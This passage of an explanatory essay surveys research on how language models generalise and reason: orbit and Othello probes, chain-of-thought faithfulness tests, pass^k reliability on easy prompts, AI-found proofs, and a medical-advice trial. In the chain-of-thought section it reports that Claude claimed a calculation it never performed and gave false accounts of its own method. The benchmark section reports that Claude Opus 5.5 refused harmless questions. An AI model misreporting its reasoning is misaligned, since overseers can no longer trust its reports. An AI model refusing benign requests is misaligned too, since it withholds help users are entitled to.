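A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a star, so an orbit alone gives almost no information about the planet's mass. But Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test orbit in the training examples, which would have been enough to determine the constant. They also repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was nonsense again.

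They applied a similar test to Othello. Models trained to predict legal moves tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When one of these models learned to draw the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. But an incomplete world model can evidently still support some transfer, because the earlier training helped a great deal with some new tasks. When asked which color had more discs, a model already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

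We can conclude little about commercial models from the orbit result. Vafa and colleagues did test o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving them a planet's positions and ten force values and asking for the missing values. The answers were mostly poor, but the prompt called the values only "outcomes", so the models had to guess that they were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

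### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of these positions was poor (R² = 0.86), so it couldn't measure the distances needed to calculate the force.

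Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary decimal coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust to their own errors. What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they received as input.

| Positions visible | Forces (R² of probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it has too little information for that. It can still predict the next position from Newton's laws, since for short time steps

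next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration comes from the force. The models that could see 100 positions made better predictions, so training a model to predict well gives it no reason to prefer Newton.

This explains much of the original failure but doesn't overturn the finding. Liu and colleagues used only probes, which showed that the forces are present in the activations but not that the models use them. They also didn't repeat the test that requires a model to apply what it has learned to a new task, and their solar systems were simpler, each with one planet and the same star. Both studies support the conclusion that we can't tell from accurate predictions which regularity a model has learned.

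### Does the written reasoning do the work?

Anyone can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, so it could be an easier way to study how the model works. Its usefulness for this depends on whether the text describes what the model computed and, separately, whether the answer depends on the text.

Anthropic found that Claude's written reasoning only sometimes matched its internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to that answer.

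Even when a model's answer is correct, its explanation of how it got there can be inaccurate. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

To test whether the answer depends on the text, researchers remove, replace or alter it. Quanta Magazine describes three such experiments:

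- **Removal:** Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30 to 60% of the reasoning steps of leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Cutting half of the steps hardly lowered the scores.
- **Replacement with dots:** Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
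- **Replacement with wrong text:** Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text in 2025, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall.

Writing dots in place of reasoning steps can help a model because even a meaningless token allows more computation, but dots can't record a result for use in a later step.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems in five ways and had 13 models finish the solutions. They used 100 problems for each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original and altered steps.

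| Change to the steps | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a sum | 80 → 22 | 98 → 73 | 99 → 92 | 98 → 99 | 96 → 78 |
| Different units | 83 → 50 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 91 | 100 → 98 | 95 → 86 |
| False claim about the problem author's view | 86 → 79 | 97 → 99 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 96 → 94 |
| Missing steps | 78 → 63 | 97 → 97 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 98 | 95 → 93 |
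| Irrelevant remarks | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 98 → 99 | 98 → 97 |

In one problem, Mark has 56 buttons and gives half away. When the altered steps contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini continued from that error and answered 27 instead of 28, so its answer clearly depended on the written steps. Some of the losses in accuracy from changed units are less serious, because many of the questions don't specify a unit, and a time in seconds can be as correct as one in minutes.

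The larger models' scores may have stayed stable because the models ignored the faulty steps or because they read and corrected them. At least some did correct them. Gemini 3 Flash called one wrong sum a typo and recalculated it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out missing steps, so its unchanged score is not evidence that the steps were unnecessary.

These results also come from easy problems and from text the researchers supplied. A model may rely less on a partial solution written by someone else than on its own, and it may not need written steps for a problem it can solve in a few operations.

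### Approximate retrieval or reasoning?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such findings. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account of approximate retrieval, the chain of thought makes a suitable continuation more likely, and it barely matters what the words are. He compares this to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. Mathematics and programming improve fastest because a program can check the answers, which gives developers a growing supply of successful examples to train on.

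Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He pointed to its May 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and said that people don't use proof-checking software when they reason either.

Mitchell observes that chains of thought improve results, that they don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of their text is unnecessary. The experiments support all three observations but are compatible with either explanation of why the models work.

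If Kambhampati is right, the content of the intermediate text should matter little, and models should do worse as problems depart from their training data. The experiments with dots and irrelevant text fit the first prediction. GPT-4o mini's 27 buttons don't fit it, because a memory aid whose wording barely mattered would not pass on a specific wrong number. The second prediction held for early models, but the best 2026 models do only slightly worse when planning tasks are obfuscated. The unit distance proof is also evidence against the second prediction, since a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. Kambhampati replies that a model can stitch together familiar steps and have the result checked. That may be true, but people also build new proofs largely out of familiar steps, so his reply leaves little difference between retrieval and reasoning.

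An experiment by Anthropic suggests how memorization and reasoning can combine. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had presumably memorized that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it used the first fact to look up the second. This is a simple form of multi-step reasoning, and the model did it without writing out the intermediate step.

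Bubeck's view is harder to test than it seems. If it means that the answer depends on the written steps, then changing a step should change the answer or prompt a correction, as happened with the buttons and the typo. The steps that researchers could delete and the made-up cosine calculation count against the view. But people also write down steps they don't need and misdescribe how they reached a conclusion, so a chain of thought with these faults could still come from humanlike reasoning.

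Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight or older models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the strongest systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another of its models. Mathematicians can use the summary to check the proof, but the summary is poor evidence of how the model found it.

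## Repeated trials and real work

Outsiders can't study the internals of the strongest models, but they can ask a model the same question many times and count its failures. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly. It may have a 3% chance of getting any question wrong, or it may always get the same 3% of questions wrong. Asking again would help in the first case but not in the second. Testers can't tell the two cases apart if they ask each question only once.

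### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The table compares four attempts by two models that are both right 97% of the time.

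| | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of error on every question | over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| Three questions in a hundred always wrong, the rest always right | 97% | 97% |

Pass@k matters when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as a programmer who runs ten versions of a function through the same tests. Pass^k matters when every attempt counts, such as when a program sends customers replies that nobody checks first. Real models make both consistent and occasional errors. In repeated runs of the car wash question, some models failed every time and others only sometimes.

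### How Google chose 544 easy prompts

Researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google applied both measures to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. The test has 136 families of four prompts, and 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture. One family shows signs with letters in several colors and asks for the color of the second letter of each word, the third letter, every vowel or the second consonant. These four prompts test the same ability but have different answers.

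The researchers built the families in four steps:

1. They collected widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, and used these and other simple questions to define 23 abilities, such as counting objects or reordering text.
2. They wrote 321 new questions, called seeds. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.
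3. They wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the picture. They kept a variant only if it also made at least one model fail, this time out of seven. This produced 315 complete families.
4. Four people tried each seed with pen and paper. The researchers dropped the families whose seed fewer than three people solved, then those with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family.

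### The family measure

Each model answered every prompt six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the estimate of pass^4 is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = *c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. A single wrong answer lowers the score from 1 to 1/3 because only a third of the possible draws of four answers from the six leave it out.

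Family pass^4 multiplies the results for the four prompts to estimate the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed. If a model answers three of the prompts correctly every time and gives five correct answers to the fourth, the family scores 1/3. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. It was between 98.5% and 100% for all 18 models in the main ranking.

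The table gives percentage scores for eight of those models. All columns except the last are for the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Single attempt | All 4 attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
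| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 8.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. If each attempt had independently had a 3% chance of failure, that average would have been about 61% (0.97 to the 16th power). If the models had instead failed 3% of the prompts every time, each in a different family, it would have been about 88%. The actual average is much closer to 88%, so repeating the prompt would not fix most of the best models' errors. GPT-6.2 Astra consistently fails about 11 of the 544 prompts and rarely fails the rest. Weaker models make intermittent errors more often. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from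 prompts that a model failed on all six attempts.

The researchers conclude from the high family pass@4 that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. But the measure is too lenient to support this, because one right answer in 16 is enough. A model that reads three of the signs correctly and gets the fourth wrong every time still scores 100%. A safer conclusion is that the models have the ability but can't apply it to every picture or wording.

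The pattern within families supports this. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the family, and in most families with any failure, the best models got three of the four prompts right every time. Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Either something about that variant is unusually hard for models or it has a fault that the researchers missed when checking it by hand. The four human testers saw only the seeds, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

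### Pictures and extra reasoning

Claude Fable 5.2 labeled one failed response for each model and prompt, and attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving a picture. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling and got 72%. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

The 73% share partly reflects how common pictures are, since 58% of the prompts contain one. But models still did clearly worse on prompts with pictures, especially the weaker models. The nine best models scored 83 to 97% on text-only families and 64 to 89% on families with pictures. People showed the opposite pattern on the original 315 seeds, doing best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%).

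In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed. Models therefore still make the mistake seen with altered riddles in early 2025, but less often.

More reasoning helped mainly with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, probably because a model can check its arithmetic by writing it out but can't use writing to recover a visual detail it didn't detect. The benefit also varied between models. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18 points overall when it wrote an average of 204 tokens of reasoning instead of 14, while Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest setting than at its lowest.

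### The effect of choosing prompts that models had failed

The test includes only prompts that had already made at least one model fail, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They are better evidence of whether weak spots from the first half of 2026 persist in later models, partly because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

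The selection may also have affected the ranking. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the test covers more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. This could partly explain why OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points because it declined to answer some of the harmless questions.

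The test doesn't establish that people are more reliable than models. On the 136 seeds in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the 12 best models were on the full set of prompts. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of the four people had solved. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to answer the same family 16 times. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People could probably avoid many of these mistakes if more depended on the answer.

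### Proofs that no training text contained

Open mathematical problems are a good test of transfer, because a model can't have seen the solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit distance problem was a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on other open problems.

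Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The ranking makes it unlikely that AI succeeded only on problems that nobody had seriously tried. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.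 A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching, whereas a general proof must cover every case.

To find such proofs, the models must have applied known methods to new problems or found new methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of changing systems. Two papers that used the trick also appeared in the solutions.

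This is good evidence of transfer, and probably of far transfer. On Barnett and Ceci's list of dimensions, the field of knowledge changed greatly, but the purpose and form did not, since the trick was taken from written proofs and used in other written proofs. Sauer's example also shows that applying an old method in a new area can be enough to solve an open problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas.

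The proofs are weaker evidence of how often transfer succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's results in research mathematics an "existence proof", meaning they establish that AI can make such contributions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them. Full solutions make up 63% of the results, or about 6% of the problems posed. The problems were very hard, so a low rate is not a sign of weakness. A proof that passes a check is valuable however many attempts failed before it, so success in mathematics depends on pass@k. Solving one problem in 16 would be enough to make a model a great mathematician, though the same success rate would make an unattended service useless.

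It also matters how much people contributed. Epoch AI uses the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. OpenAI attributes almost all of its 372 results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). These results are better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, on which Alpöge and Claude worked together. Leech and colleagues add that the results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which rules out a search by thousands of agents. However, OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

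### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often AI agents succeeded and failed at tasks the company's researchers gave them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls this coding work complex inference coding.

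The gap may be partly because monitoring mostly means recognizing signs of trouble, while serving code has to run fast and fit into a large existing system. But the tasks also differ in length, how clearly a researcher can state the goal, and how easily an agent can test its own work. The success rates don't show which of these differences contribute to the gap.

The doubling since March is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The models improved over those months, but the software around them and the researchers' instructions may have improved too. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and if they learned to keep for themselves the tasks at which agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which would have lowered the rate. Comparing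 only tasks of two to four hours removes only part of this problem, because tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

A success could also reflect practice on similar tasks rather than transfer. A controlled test can change one fact and keep everything else the same, but in real work the task, tools, instructions and person checking the result all vary together.

### A trial with members of the public

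Random assignment solves one of these problems, because participants don't choose whether to use a model. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran such a trial on medical advice with colleagues and published it in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and 1,298 people in the United Kingdom had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

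| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models' ability to identify the conditions was evidently not enough to help their users. The models alone were also much worse at choosing the next step than at identifying the condition, so a test of diagnosis would have overestimated the quality of their advice even without a user involved.

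The conversations suggest several causes. People often left out symptoms, models sometimes misinterpreted what they wrote, and some people didn't act on a correct suggestion. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The trial can't fully separate the model's part in these failures from the user's. When tested alone, the models received the complete scenario, but in conversation they had to get it from the user. Doctors also hear incomplete accounts, and they ask questions to fill the gaps, so a model that gives advice without asking lacks a skill that medical exam questions don't test. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully or be too frightened to do so.

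All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants and predicted their results poorly, so a rerun with newer models would again need human participants.
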